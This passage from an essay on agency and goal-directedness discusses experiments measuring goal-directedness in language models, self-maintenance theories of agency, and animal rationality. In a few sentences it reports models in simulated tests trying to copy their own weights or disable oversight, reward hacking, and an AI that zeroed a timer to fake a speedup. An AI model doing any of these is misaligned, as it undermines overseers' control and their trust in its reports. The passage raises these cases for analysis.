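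An observer could score one mouse by treating the other as part of its surroundings, like the wind in the grid. This works as long as the other mouse's policy is stable, but not if it changes in response. Competition therefore makes the measure much harder to apply, which matters for software that deals with people and other software. Each mouse may still have a definite goal, even if it is hard to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions.

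### Ability and effort

A system can do badly at a task because it can't do better or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

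(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, and full use of its measuring skills would give 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, it scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) ≈ 0.67. A model with poor measuring skills can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

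Everitt and colleagues gave language models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. There were four tasks:

- build the highest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them;
- divide blocks of known height into two towers of roughly equal height, without building them;
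- work out such a division and build it, while the program randomly changes some of the model's actions and inserts distracting passages from Wikipedia;
- do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To measure each model's capabilities, they tested the steps separately. For the two-block tower, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed highest. The average height of those towers was the height the model should have reached if it had fully used its capabilities.

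Eight models were tested in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it may have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

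In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of its five blocks once. Two of the readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm. A single reading of a block that size is typically off by nearly a centimetre, so these readings don't reliably show which block is larger. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it built its towers without taking any, and they were not the best possible.

Ranking the models by goal-directedness gave a different order from ranking them by ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out which towers to build. It therefore scored lower on goal-directedness than some models that were worse at building. The goal-directedness ranking was roughly the same on all four tasks and, with a few exceptions, similar in a test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower.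 This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model, at least in block-building tasks.

Everitt and colleagues tested whether the models did worse on larger tasks simply because they had to process more text. When the Gemini models were led through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation, they generally did better than when they had to organise the same steps themselves. Text length therefore can't be the whole explanation. Some of the difference may still come from a limited ability to organise a task, although the logs show that their general approach was nearly always right.

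Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it stayed well below what it could have achieved.

The method assumes that models use their full abilities on the small tasks. If a model also takes too few measurements when measuring is its only task, the researchers will underestimate its ability, and its score will be too high. A low score doesn't have to mean that a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, so it may be trading accuracy for speed. These are also early results. Developers have since replaced all eight models, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because the ones they tried often invented the environment's replies.

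### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time, with the whole grid visible as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. All the model's moves were optimal on open floors, but only 67% were in the most maze-like grids. Its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. By the older standard of plasticity, this is good evidence that the model was heading for the goal square rather than repeating a fixed pattern of moves.

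Other grids tested whether the model could pursue one thing as a means to another. In one, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in 100% of runs. This alone doesn't show that the model fetched the key only to open the door, because a system that always collects keys before going to the goal would do just as well.

Arghal and colleagues therefore removed the door and left the key where it was. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. In the other 83%, it left the key alone, as an agent that values the key only as a means should. About 97% of all its moves were optimal. Of the rest, 75% went towards the key, so only around 2% of all its moves were detours towards the key.

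A third grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without the key.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions don't fully override this association. The prompt may also have contributed, because its explanation of keys and doors may have suggested that a key would matter. The description "reach the goal square" predicts nearly everything the model does in these grids, and it predicts slightly more if we add a tendency to go after keys. The grid with the locked door could not distinguish between these two descriptions, because both predict that the model will fetch the key.

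### Looking for a map inside the model

A model may take a wrong turn because it isn't heading for the goal or because it has misread the grid. Its moves alone may not show which, so some researchers look inside the model. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will work. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They think this is because networks can achieve the same goal in too many different ways for a classifier to recognise it.

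That experiment compared the weights of many separate networks. Arghal and colleagues instead examined the activity inside a single model while it worked, where the same fact may be represented more consistently. They used *probes*, small classifiers trained to detect a particular fact from this activity. One probe took the activity and a square's coordinates, and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. It classified about 70% of squares correctly. It located the agent and the goal well, but tended to give neighbouring squares the same labels and was much less reliable about walls. When restricted to a single square for the goal, it was off by less than two steps on average, even in the largest grids.

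After the model had written out its reasoning, the probe's accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% to 60%, but a second kind of probe became better at predicting the next move. Its accuracy rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it also predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, though, because real routes often continue in the same direction for several squares.

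Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the maps that the probe had recovered. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. They take this as evidence that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because about half of the wrong moves would be right even on a map unrelated to the model. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal.

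The recovered map also may not be what the model believes. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, but only 82.5% were optimal on the recovered map. If the model had acted on that map, we would expect the opposite. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the comparison was too strict, because it forced the probe to choose one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several possible positions for each, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal, so some of this improvement was bound to happen.

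Even an accurate probe shows only that the model's activity carries information about the goal. To test whether the model uses the information, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activity with its activity on a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. If the model used the map that the probes had found to choose its moves, the replacement should have changed those moves. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had read the map, didn't change them. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in all layers at once, either where the text describes the grid or immediately before the model gives its move. Replacing all the activity where the text describes the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the map.

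## Must an agent have something at stake in the world?

In Arghal and colleagues' grids, GPT-OSS-20B usually headed for the goal square. But the researchers had chosen that square, and nothing would have happened to the model if it had not moved. A bacterium, by contrast, starves if it stays away from food. Some philosophers and biologists think that only a system that must act to keep existing has goals of its own, because things can go well or badly only for such a system.

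### Norms that come from staying alive

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start from the everyday idea that an agent does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in its surroundings. They turn this into three conditions. An agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings, without an observer drawing the line. It has to be an active source of what happens between it and those surroundings. And the norm it acts by has to come from its own organisation. They apply these conditions to five cases:

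| Case | Separate individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming up a food gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tremor starts in the person's own body but doesn't serve any norm of that body. The kitten needs to stay warm, but its mother is the one warming it.

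Unlike Rosenblueth and colleagues, Barandiaran and colleagues don't require an active system to supply the energy for what it does, since that requirement could exclude a gliding bird. Someone who dives off a cliff moves through the air in much the same way as someone who falls off it. The diver's muscles changed the situation from standing to falling, and gravity then pulled the diver down. To be an active source, a system only has to be able to repeatedly change the conditions of its exchange with its surroundings.

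The condition about norms is the most distinctive. A living cell is a network of chemical reactions that makes its own enzymes and membrane, which in turn keep the reactions going. Any one of these processes would run down if cut off from the rest. The cell is therefore *precarious*, meaning that it lasts only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself, which takes energy and materials from outside. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that this gives the cell norms that nobody had to assign to it, because some conditions are good for its continuation and others are bad. The cell can fail to keep itself going, so these norms differ from the laws of nature, which a planet can't fail to follow.

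A thermostat's norm comes from the person who sets it. That person could choose 25 degrees as easily as 19, and the thermostat doesn't fall apart if the room stays cold. DQN's programmers likewise chose the game score as its reward. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that someone fixed from outside.

Barandiaran and colleagues nearly reverse Butlin's verdicts. Butlin counts DQN as an agent whether or not its moves help it to survive. On a strict reading of Butlin's condition, a bacterium that inherited its way of finding food, and so did not learn it, isn't an agent, though Barandiaran and colleagues treat it as a model case of one.

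### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

*E. coli* can't see where the sugar is, so it compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds earlier. When the concentration rises, the enzyme that signals to the cell's motors becomes less active. These motors turn its flagella, the long filaments it swims with. With less signal, the motors are more likely to keep turning in the direction that keeps the flagella bundled, so the cell swims straight. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles. Meanwhile, a slower chemical change in the receptors returns the enzyme to its usual activity. The cell therefore tumbles at its usual rate wherever the concentration is steady, even if it is high.

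Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and each tumble points it up or down the gradient at random. Its runs last 1.2 seconds when it heads up and 0.9 seconds when it heads down. One run of each kind takes it 24 micrometres up and 18 down, so it climbs 6 micrometres in 2.1 seconds, or nearly 3 micrometres per second.

Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the cell detects the gradient only as a series of changes in one quantity. It has no information about its movement through space. If a goal requires an inner state that represents the end point, as Okasha suggests, the cell probably doesn't have a goal, because nothing in it seems to represent where the sugar is. The self-maintenance account doesn't require such a state. Sugar gives the cell energy and material for rebuilding itself, so swimming up the gradient helps preserve the cell.

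However, the steering mechanism doesn't depend on whether a chemical feeds the cell. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, as long as its receptors detect them. One could call this a mistake by the cell, like a bird pecking at a plastic pellet. But then the need for food only explains why the behaviour counts as a mistake, and doesn't guide the behaviour as it happens. The bacterium in Barandiaran and colleagues' table avoids this problem because its swimming depends on its metabolism. They leave open what to say about a reflex or other mechanism that benefits an organism but works independently of the rest of it.

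### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define *semantic* information, the information that is meaningful to a system, as the part of the system's correlation with its surroundings that is causally necessary for it to maintain its own existence. They propose measuring it by scrambling the correlation and checking whether the system then does worse at staying in existence.

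Some birds hide food and remember where they put it. If each bird were suddenly moved to a different forest with just as much hidden food, its memory would be intact but would no longer match its surroundings, so it would be more likely to die within a year. Swapping rocks between fields, by contrast, would hardly change how many crumble in a year. A hurricane depends on a constant flow of energy, as a bird does, but if it were moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air, it would be in much the same state an hour later. So the correlations that rocks and hurricanes have with their surroundings do very little to help them persist.

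A bacterium picks up new information as it swims, so moving it once isn't enough. One has to keep scrambling the surroundings' influence on the cell without changing the cell's influence on the surroundings. The cell in the example would then lengthen its runs at random moments. Its runs would last 1.05 seconds on average in both directions, and it would stop drifting towards the sugar. If food were scarce, it would probably starve sooner, which would show that the information was meaningful. In a broth with plenty of sugar everywhere, the same scrambling would do no harm. Information can also have negative value, because a mutant that senses food and swims away from it would do better with its signals scrambled.

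The method also gives an amount in bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulate an agent in the middle of a row of five places, with food equally likely to be in any of them. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But it can eat from one place away, so food in any of the three middle places is already within reach. It only needs to know whether the food is at the far left, within reach or at the far right. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the meaningful information is

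2 × 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 0.93 + 0.44 = 1.37 bits.

The other 0.95 bits could be scrambled without making the agent any more likely to starve.

To apply the test to real systems, one has to decide what counts as staying in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy, meaning that the system is likely to be in one of relatively few states. They cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* cell can be arranged in about 2⁴⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ways for every one that makes a living cell. A system that could be in almost any arrangement is therefore almost certainly not alive. They acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee life, because a low-entropy system can still be in a state in which it can't maintain itself.

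AlexNet scores zero on this test over a working day, even though its label can carry up to log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of information about a picture. If someone scrambled the connection between pictures and labels, AlexNet would mislabel pictures, but its weights and the computer it runs on would be in the same condition that evening.

Over a longer period the result could be different. Suppose a company deletes any classifier whose accuracy falls below 90%. Scrambling AlexNet's information would then shorten its existence, so by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition some of that information would be meaningful. Barandiaran and colleagues could still deny that AlexNet has a stake, because the company maintains it and AlexNet does nothing to produce itself. Depending on others wouldn't be enough to rule out a stake, since a kitten also depends on others for milk, but the kitten's body uses that milk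 to grow and repair itself.

Unlike accounts based on selection or learning, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition ignores a system's history, so Swampman's information about where to find water would be meaningful from his first minute. The definition does depend on what counts as survival, and on the choice of boundary, time span and starting conditions, much as Abel and colleagues say agency depends on a frame. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that one could look for the boundary and time span that give the most meaningful information, and count a system as an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of this information.

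### Is self-maintenance enough?

The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024) that algorithms only imitate agency. Organisms manufacture themselves, while an algorithm runs on a machine people built and works towards a target they supplied. Engineers keep software separate from hardware, but an organism has no such division. An organism also lives in what Jaeger calls a large world, where most problems are poorly defined and it has to find out what is relevant. An algorithm's world is small because someone has already defined its problems.

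Language-model agents make the last contrast harder to defend, because people give them vague tasks in ordinary words and the agents often have to work out what is relevant. Jaeger could reply that they learned to do this from text by people who had already worked out what was relevant. But the charge of mimicry depends mainly on whether an agent must manufacture itself, which an algorithm would not do even if it handled every problem as well as a person.

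López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, agree that agency in living things is based on self-maintenance but argue that it requires more. They distinguish four properties. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that keep its own processes going. It is goal-directed if it tends to maintain what it needs to stay viable. It is an agent if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings based on what may happen. It is open-ended if it can change the range of things it could do or need in the future.

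They object that persistence is too permissive a test for agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour. They list Barandiaran and colleagues among those who rely on such a test. This isn't quite fair, because Barandiaran and colleagues also require the norm to come from the system itself, which would exclude the thermostat. A candle flame is a harder case, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the flame does nothing to adjust its exchange with its surroundings when its supply of wax or air changes.

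López-Díaz and Gershenson think an organism can be oriented towards the future without a separate device for making predictions. Its parts wear out at different rates, and it has to replace each one before that part fails, so its present state already prepares for something that hasn't happened. Suppose one cell makes a digestive enzyme only when a sugar arrives, while another starts making it when it detects a different chemical that usually comes before the sugar. The second cell anticipates the sugar in this sense, though it may not represent the future at all.

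It isn't clear how much the anticipation requirement excludes. A bacterium that keeps swimming because the concentration of food is rising benefits only if it continues to rise, so its behaviour is already a kind of prediction. If that counts as anticipation, most organisms that move towards food meet the requirement. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose measurable signs of anticipation that could help settle such cases. They also allow that a nonliving system could be an agent if it regenerated itself, had norms based on its own viability, and showed anticipation.

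### Charging docks and hunger strikes

A robot could be built to maintain itself. Robot vacuum cleaners already return to a dock to charge when their batteries run low, and one that couldn't find its dock would soon stop. But its owner could leave it in a cupboard for a year, recharge it and use it again, whereas a bacterium without energy can't repair itself and eventually breaks down. To be precarious in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense, a robot would have to keep rebuilding the parts that do the rebuilding. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, and they say explicitly that agency doesn't require life. So the objection refutes only the claim that machines can never have a stake.

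Goals that harm a person's own survival are harder to explain. Smokers smoke, mountaineers climb dangerous peaks, and a hunger striker may refuse food until she dies. The problem extends to other animals, such as Pacific salmon, which swim upstream to spawn and then die. If every goal came from the need to stay alive, these would all have to be errors, but a hunger striker who knows what she is doing doesn't seem to be making one.

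Barandiaran and colleagues anticipate part of this by saying that a person can also have norms that come from maintaining habits, a coherent way of behaving, or psychological stability. This fits smoking fairly well, because each cigarette makes the next one more likely, so the habit keeps itself going and can do so at the expense of the body. One would have to say that the hunger striker is maintaining her identity as someone who doesn't give in.

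This answer makes it harder to exclude software. If a habit can create norms by keeping itself going, then a move that DQN keeps repeating because each reward makes it more likely to do so might create them too. A defender could say that the habit must belong to a wider network of habits that need one another, and that DQN has no such network. That may be true, but the defender would have to examine DQN to show it, and could no longer exclude DQN just because it isn't alive.

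A weaker claim is that an agent's first goals come from staying alive, but its later goals can be about anything. This allows for the hunger striker, who must once have wanted food. But it needs an argument that goals can't start in any other way, such as through training by reward.

The philosopher Tyler Burge finds agency in very simple organisms without grounding it in self-maintenance. In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), he counts a paramecium, a single-celled organism, as acting when it swims by beating its hairlike cilia. For Burge, this is action because the behaviour is functional and coordinated, and comes from the whole organism rather than just one part. The paramecium doesn't have to perceive or want anything. If Burge is right, one can explain why a bacterium acts without saying that its existence depends on the action. But his account concerns organisms with biological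 functions, so it doesn't establish that software can act.

Some language models behave as if they had a stake. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests in simulated settings in which models tried to copy their own weights or to disable oversight that interfered with a goal. On the self-maintenance account, this behavior doesn't give a model a stake, because its weights stay on a disk without the model doing anything. A bacterium has goals because it must keep itself going, while a model may try to keep itself going because it couldn't otherwise reach a goal it already has.

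Miehling and colleagues define agency in a way that avoids this issue. Their definition requires autonomy in *means*, the ability to work out how to reach a given goal, but not autonomy in *ends*, the ability to generate one's own goals. A language-model agent that chooses how to fix a bug has some autonomy in means, even if it would never have fixed the bug without being asked.

### Do the parts have to care?

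*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, develops Dennett's 2017 proposal that a genuine mind needs parts that have simpler forms of caring and agency themselves. On this view, complex desires are made of simpler ones. The simplest level, as in the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's work, consists of pairs of physical processes that would soon run down alone but last longer together because they slow each other's decline.

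The talk compares a typical corporation with a volunteer club. The corporation aims for profit, and still does after replacing an employee. The club's goals depend on what its members want, so a hiking club that several climbers join may start to organise climbing trips. The corporation is also easier to deceive, because someone could satisfy its single aim on paper by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, whereas deceiving the club would require deceiving each member about something different.

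According to the talk, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is more like the corporation. It has a very complex model of the game but only a thin goal, and the same may be true of language models. This would explain why people hesitate to say that AlphaGo cares about winning, however well it plays.

The comparison with the club gives a good reason to think that goals spread over many parts are harder to fake, but a weaker reason to think that only such goals are real, since a person can care intensely about one thing. A programmer could also give a system a hundred separate reward signals, so that faking one would leave the other ninety-nine unsatisfied. The view implies that this system still wouldn't care, because none of its parts do. The view therefore depends on its claim about caring at the lowest level, which the comparison doesn't support.

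The talk treats caring as a functional pattern that other materials could realise in principle. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, thinks the hardware matters more. A digital computer has to suppress random fluctuations in its components to run its programs correctly. Kiefer argues that living things instead use such fluctuations to generate their own actions, and that this is essential to desire, so a simulated agent has no motivation of its own, even if the program includes randomness. Analogue hardware that used its own noise might be different. Kiefer also doubts that agency is essentially a drive for self-preservation at any cost, at least if "self" is defined narrowly.

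Kiefer's evidence includes reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. He says we should expect this from a system that has no motivation of its own. But we should also expect it on any hardware if the reward is a poor measure of what the designers want. To see whether the hardware makes a difference, one would have to compare digital and analogue systems trained on the same flawed reward.

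### Three meanings of "world-involvement"

People often say that agents must be involved in the world and that software isn't. They may mean that an agent needs a body, that its actions must affect its later inputs, or that it must have a stake in what happens. (Some philosophers mean something else again, that a thinker has to answer to how things really are.) These are separate properties, as familiar examples show:

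| System | Has a body | Affects its inputs | Has a stake by Barandiaran and colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | No | No |
| DQN playing Atari | No | Yes | No |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language-model agent | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, argues that embodiment is important because agents must be able to sense and manipulate the world they inhabit. Miller allows that a system can be an agent within a limited world, such as a simple game, but holds that its agency is then limited too. On this argument, a robot body would make a language model more of an agent because the model could sense and change more of the world.

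The argument supports having a body mainly because a body lets an agent affect its own inputs. A language-model agent that reads files, edits them and sees the results already affects its inputs to some extent, though in a narrower world than a robot's. Butlin's condition requires only this kind of interaction and the right kind of learning. Barandiaran and colleagues require much more, and a robot body wouldn't provide it. If a language model dropped a cup while controlling a robot arm, the cup would break, but neither the model nor the arm would be any closer to breaking down.

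## Do minds respond to information in a way that differs in kind?

Some philosophers say that software isn't involved in the world, by which they mean that it only turns inputs into outputs, while a thinker tries to get things right and can realise that it has got them wrong. This is different from saying that software lacks a body or has nothing at stake. If these philosophers are right, minds respond to information in a way that differs in kind from what a thermostat or an image classifier does, and more memory or better sensors wouldn't remove that difference.

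"A difference in kind" can mean several things, one of which is a sharp threshold. Suppose each infected person infects 0.9 others on average. After fifty rounds, 100 cases shrink to 100 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5. If each person infects 1.1 others instead, 100 cases grow to 100 × 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 11,700. A small difference in how easily the infection spreads determines whether it dies out or becomes an epidemic.

A difference in kind can also mean that some behaviour needs a different type of explanation. The essay *two kinds of purposive action* contrasts actions that happen because they are reasonable with actions that happen because the agent thinks they are reasonable. A bird that hatched with a tendency to peck at red food acts sensibly because of natural selection, and needn't think it has a reason. A shopper who chooses the red berries because she has read that the white ones are poisonous does think she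 has a reason.

A difference in kind can also mean that a new capacity changes the capacities a creature already had. People who have learned to read no longer see a printed word as just a pattern of lines. Some philosophers think that reason has changed human perception and desire just as thoroughly.

### What gradual evolution rules out

Darwin wrote in 1871 that the human mind differs from the minds of the higher animals in degree and not in kind. Evolution seems to support him, because each generation closely resembled the one before it, so no fully rational child ever had parents without any trace of reason.

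Gradual change can cross a threshold, as when a pathogen mutates until each case causes, on average, more than one other. A difference can also exist without a sharp boundary. Nobody can name the day on which a child began to speak a language, yet a newborn can't speak one and a ten-year-old can. Given evolution, reason can't have appeared complete in a single generation, and it very probably had forerunners in other animals. But human behaviour may still need another type of explanation, and reason may have changed the capacities it grew out of.

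Woodward (2024) holds that humans differ in kind from other animals despite their shared origins. On this view, humans have repurposed psychological capacities found across the animal kingdom, and this makes them uniquely capable of rationality, which Woodward understands as responding appropriately to value. Humans aren't rational from the start, and Woodward locates the difference in kind in their potential to become rational.

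### Finding no coin in one's pocket

Donald Davidson argued in *Rational Animals* (1982) that only creatures with language have beliefs. His example is someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and is surprised to find no coin. For Davidson, being surprised means noticing that what one believed differs from how things are, which requires the concept of a belief, including the idea that a belief can be false. He thought a creature could get this idea only by communicating with others about a world they share.

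The doubtful step in Davidson's argument is the claim that having beliefs requires the concept of a belief. The Q-learner corrects its estimates without any concept of an estimate, and Davidson could fairly say that this isn't surprise. But suppose a dog looks for its ball behind the sofa, doesn't find it, and goes to look under the table. Its search makes sense only given where it thought the ball was. The dog can't think about its own beliefs, but that doesn't show that it has none.

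Davidson also argued that having one belief requires having many related ones. To believe that a cat went up an oak tree, a dog would need many other beliefs about trees, and it is hard to say which of them it has. This is a good reason to doubt that the words "oak tree" capture what the dog believes, but a weaker reason to doubt that it believes anything.

*Are Humans the only Rational Animals?* proposes an experiment in which an animal learns that a source of information is unreliable, then encounters the same source in a new context. If the animal immediately hesitates to follow the source, there is some reason to think it has registered the source as unreliable. This would go beyond ordinary thoughts about food or danger, though it wouldn't show that the animal can think about anyone's beliefs. The handout suggests that such a result might point to a difference of degree rather than kind.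 Experimenters would first have to rule out the simpler explanation that the animal has just come to dislike the source, as a rat dislikes sugar that made it ill.

### An environment and a world

In *Mind and World* (1994), the philosopher John McDowell distinguishes living in an environment from being open to a world. An animal's biological needs determine what counts as a problem or an opportunity in its surroundings. A person can also take an interest in how things are apart from those needs, and can ask whether an apparent reason really is one.

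McDowell gets to this distinction by asking how experience can justify a belief. A blow to the head might cause someone to believe it is raining, but it wouldn't give her a reason to believe it, as seeing rain would. McDowell argues that experience can give reasons only if it presents things as being a certain way, which the person could accept or reject. He concludes that human perception must already involve concepts. Animals without concepts also perceive, but not in this way. McDowell allows that an animal running from danger responds to something that is in fact a reason to run, though it can't consider whether the reason is good enough.

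The idea that animals only serve their biological needs is easy to question, since monkeys in Harry Harlow's experiments around 1950 took mechanical puzzles apart without any reward. The more important question is whether only a creature with concepts can have reasons. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley grants for the sake of argument that reasons for belief require concepts. She denies it follows that reasons for action require them too, because knowing what to do isn't just having the right beliefs about what one should do.

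Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, makes a related distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what current AI systems do *reckoning*, which means processing representations, however skilfully. *Judgment* requires a system to distinguish its representations from the world they are about, and to care enough about the world to give up a representation that doesn't fit it. The AI that set a timer to zero instead of speeding up a function illustrates reckoning without judgment, because a system with judgment would know that changing the timer doesn't make the function faster.

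Smith argues that a system treats its representations as true or false only if it puts the world first, that it can't do so unless something matters to it, and that nothing matters to current AI systems. He doesn't claim that no machine could ever have judgment. The second step of his argument needs the most defence. A coding agent that thinks it has fixed a bug, runs the tests, sees them fail and starts again is already giving up a representation that didn't fit. Smith could reply that the test results are only further input, and that people decided they should count. But if the agent also distrusts tests that pass on code it can see is broken, it is hard to say what it lacks, except that it doesn't care. The argument therefore needs an account of caring, which people who base agency on self-maintenance try to provide.

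Djedovic (2020) argues in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation* that life and mind lie on a spectrum and do not differ in kind. On this account, all living things are agents, and simple ones respond directly to what their surroundings offer. More complex agents face more uncertainty, so they sometimes have to take the world to be a certain way, whether or not it is, and act on that. Djedovic considers this the beginning of cognition, and thinks cognition seems categorically different because it is so salient to creatures that have it.

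### Does reason transform perception and desire?

In *Additive Theories of Rationality*, Boyle (2012) argues against the common assumption that humans perceive and want things much as other animals do, with an added ability to reason about those perceptions and wants. He calls this an additive theory. In *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, Ward finds the same assumption in recent work on how minds depend on bodies, which tends to treat reasoning as a separate layer on top of skilled movement.

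Boyle thinks that additive theories have the same problems as Descartes's division between mind and body. Suppose a woman wants a slice of cake and judges that she shouldn't eat it. If her desire is just like a dog's and her reason is a separate capacity, it is unclear how her reason could influence the desire except by holding it back, as an owner holds back a dog. It is also unclear why the cake tempts the same person who judges against eating it. Boyle proposes instead that a rational creature's desire for cake already involves seeing something good about eating it, so reasoning can address the desire directly. He concludes in *Essentially Rational Animals* that rationality transforms all our principal mental powers and makes our minds different in kind.

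This argument works only if a capacity that reason hasn't transformed must stay separate from it. The experiments on rats give some reason to doubt this, since a goal-directed system and a habit system may both contribute to a single lever press by one animal. Visual illusions are also awkward for Boyle. When two equal lines have arrowheads, pointing outward on one and inward on the other, they look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Boyle could reply that this person can still refuse to believe what she seems to see, which a creature without reason can't do, but an additive theory also predicts this difference.

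The talk *Transformative Theories of Rationality* makes a more direct objection. It separates perception's role in giving us knowledge from our ability to reflect on what we perceive, and argues that if other animals don't perceive in exactly the sense we do, they don't perceive at all. This would be a serious problem for Boyle, since almost everyone thinks a hawk can see a mouse. But Boyle can say that perception comes in two forms, just as swimming and walking are both ways of moving. The objection succeeds only if the ability to reflect makes no difference to what perceiving is.

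### Sheba and the sweets

Hurley's main claim is that an animal can have reasons for action that it can't carry over from one context to another. She calls these "islands of practical rationality". She also defended this claim in *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003).

One of her examples is Sheba, a chimpanzee whom the psychologist Sarah Boysen tested with two dishes of sweets. The dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimp, and Sheba got the remaining dish. If the dishes held one sweet and four, she had to point to the single sweet to get four. Sheba kept pointing to the dish with more sweets, at a rate well above chance. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to use. Without further training, Sheba began to choose the smaller numeral and so got more sweets. When the real sweets came back, she returned to pointing at the larger number.

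Hurley suggests that the numerals made a reason available to Sheba that she couldn't use when she faced the sweets themselves. Sheba may instead have known what to do but been unable to stop herself from reaching for the bigger pile. Boysen later tested a group of chimps with a numeral in one dish and sweets in the other. If self-control were the problem, this should have been especially hard, because a numeral has no appeal next to a sweet. Three chimps did as well as they did with two numerals, and two performed at chance. Hurley thinks this favours her explanation, though so few animals provide only weak evidence. She says her argument requires only that her explanation be possible.

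Chimps may also reason better about rivals than about helpers. In one early experiment, a helper saw where someone hid a reward, but the boxes were swapped while the helper was away. When the helper returned, chimps followed the helper's advice even though they had seen the swap. In another experiment, low-ranking chimps competing with a dominant one went more often for food that the dominant chimp hadn't seen anyone hide. Hurley speculates that this ability evolved to work best in competition.

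People's reasoning depends on context as well. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which they had to turn over to check the rule "if a card has D on one side, it has 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Between 90% and 95% get this wrong, including people with training in logic. They do much better when the rule sets a requirement for receiving a benefit, such as "if you drink beer, you must be an adult". Unlike Sheba, though, people can usually follow an explanation of why the two problems are the same. Hurley accepts that human concepts are more general, but denies that acting for a reason requires so much generality.

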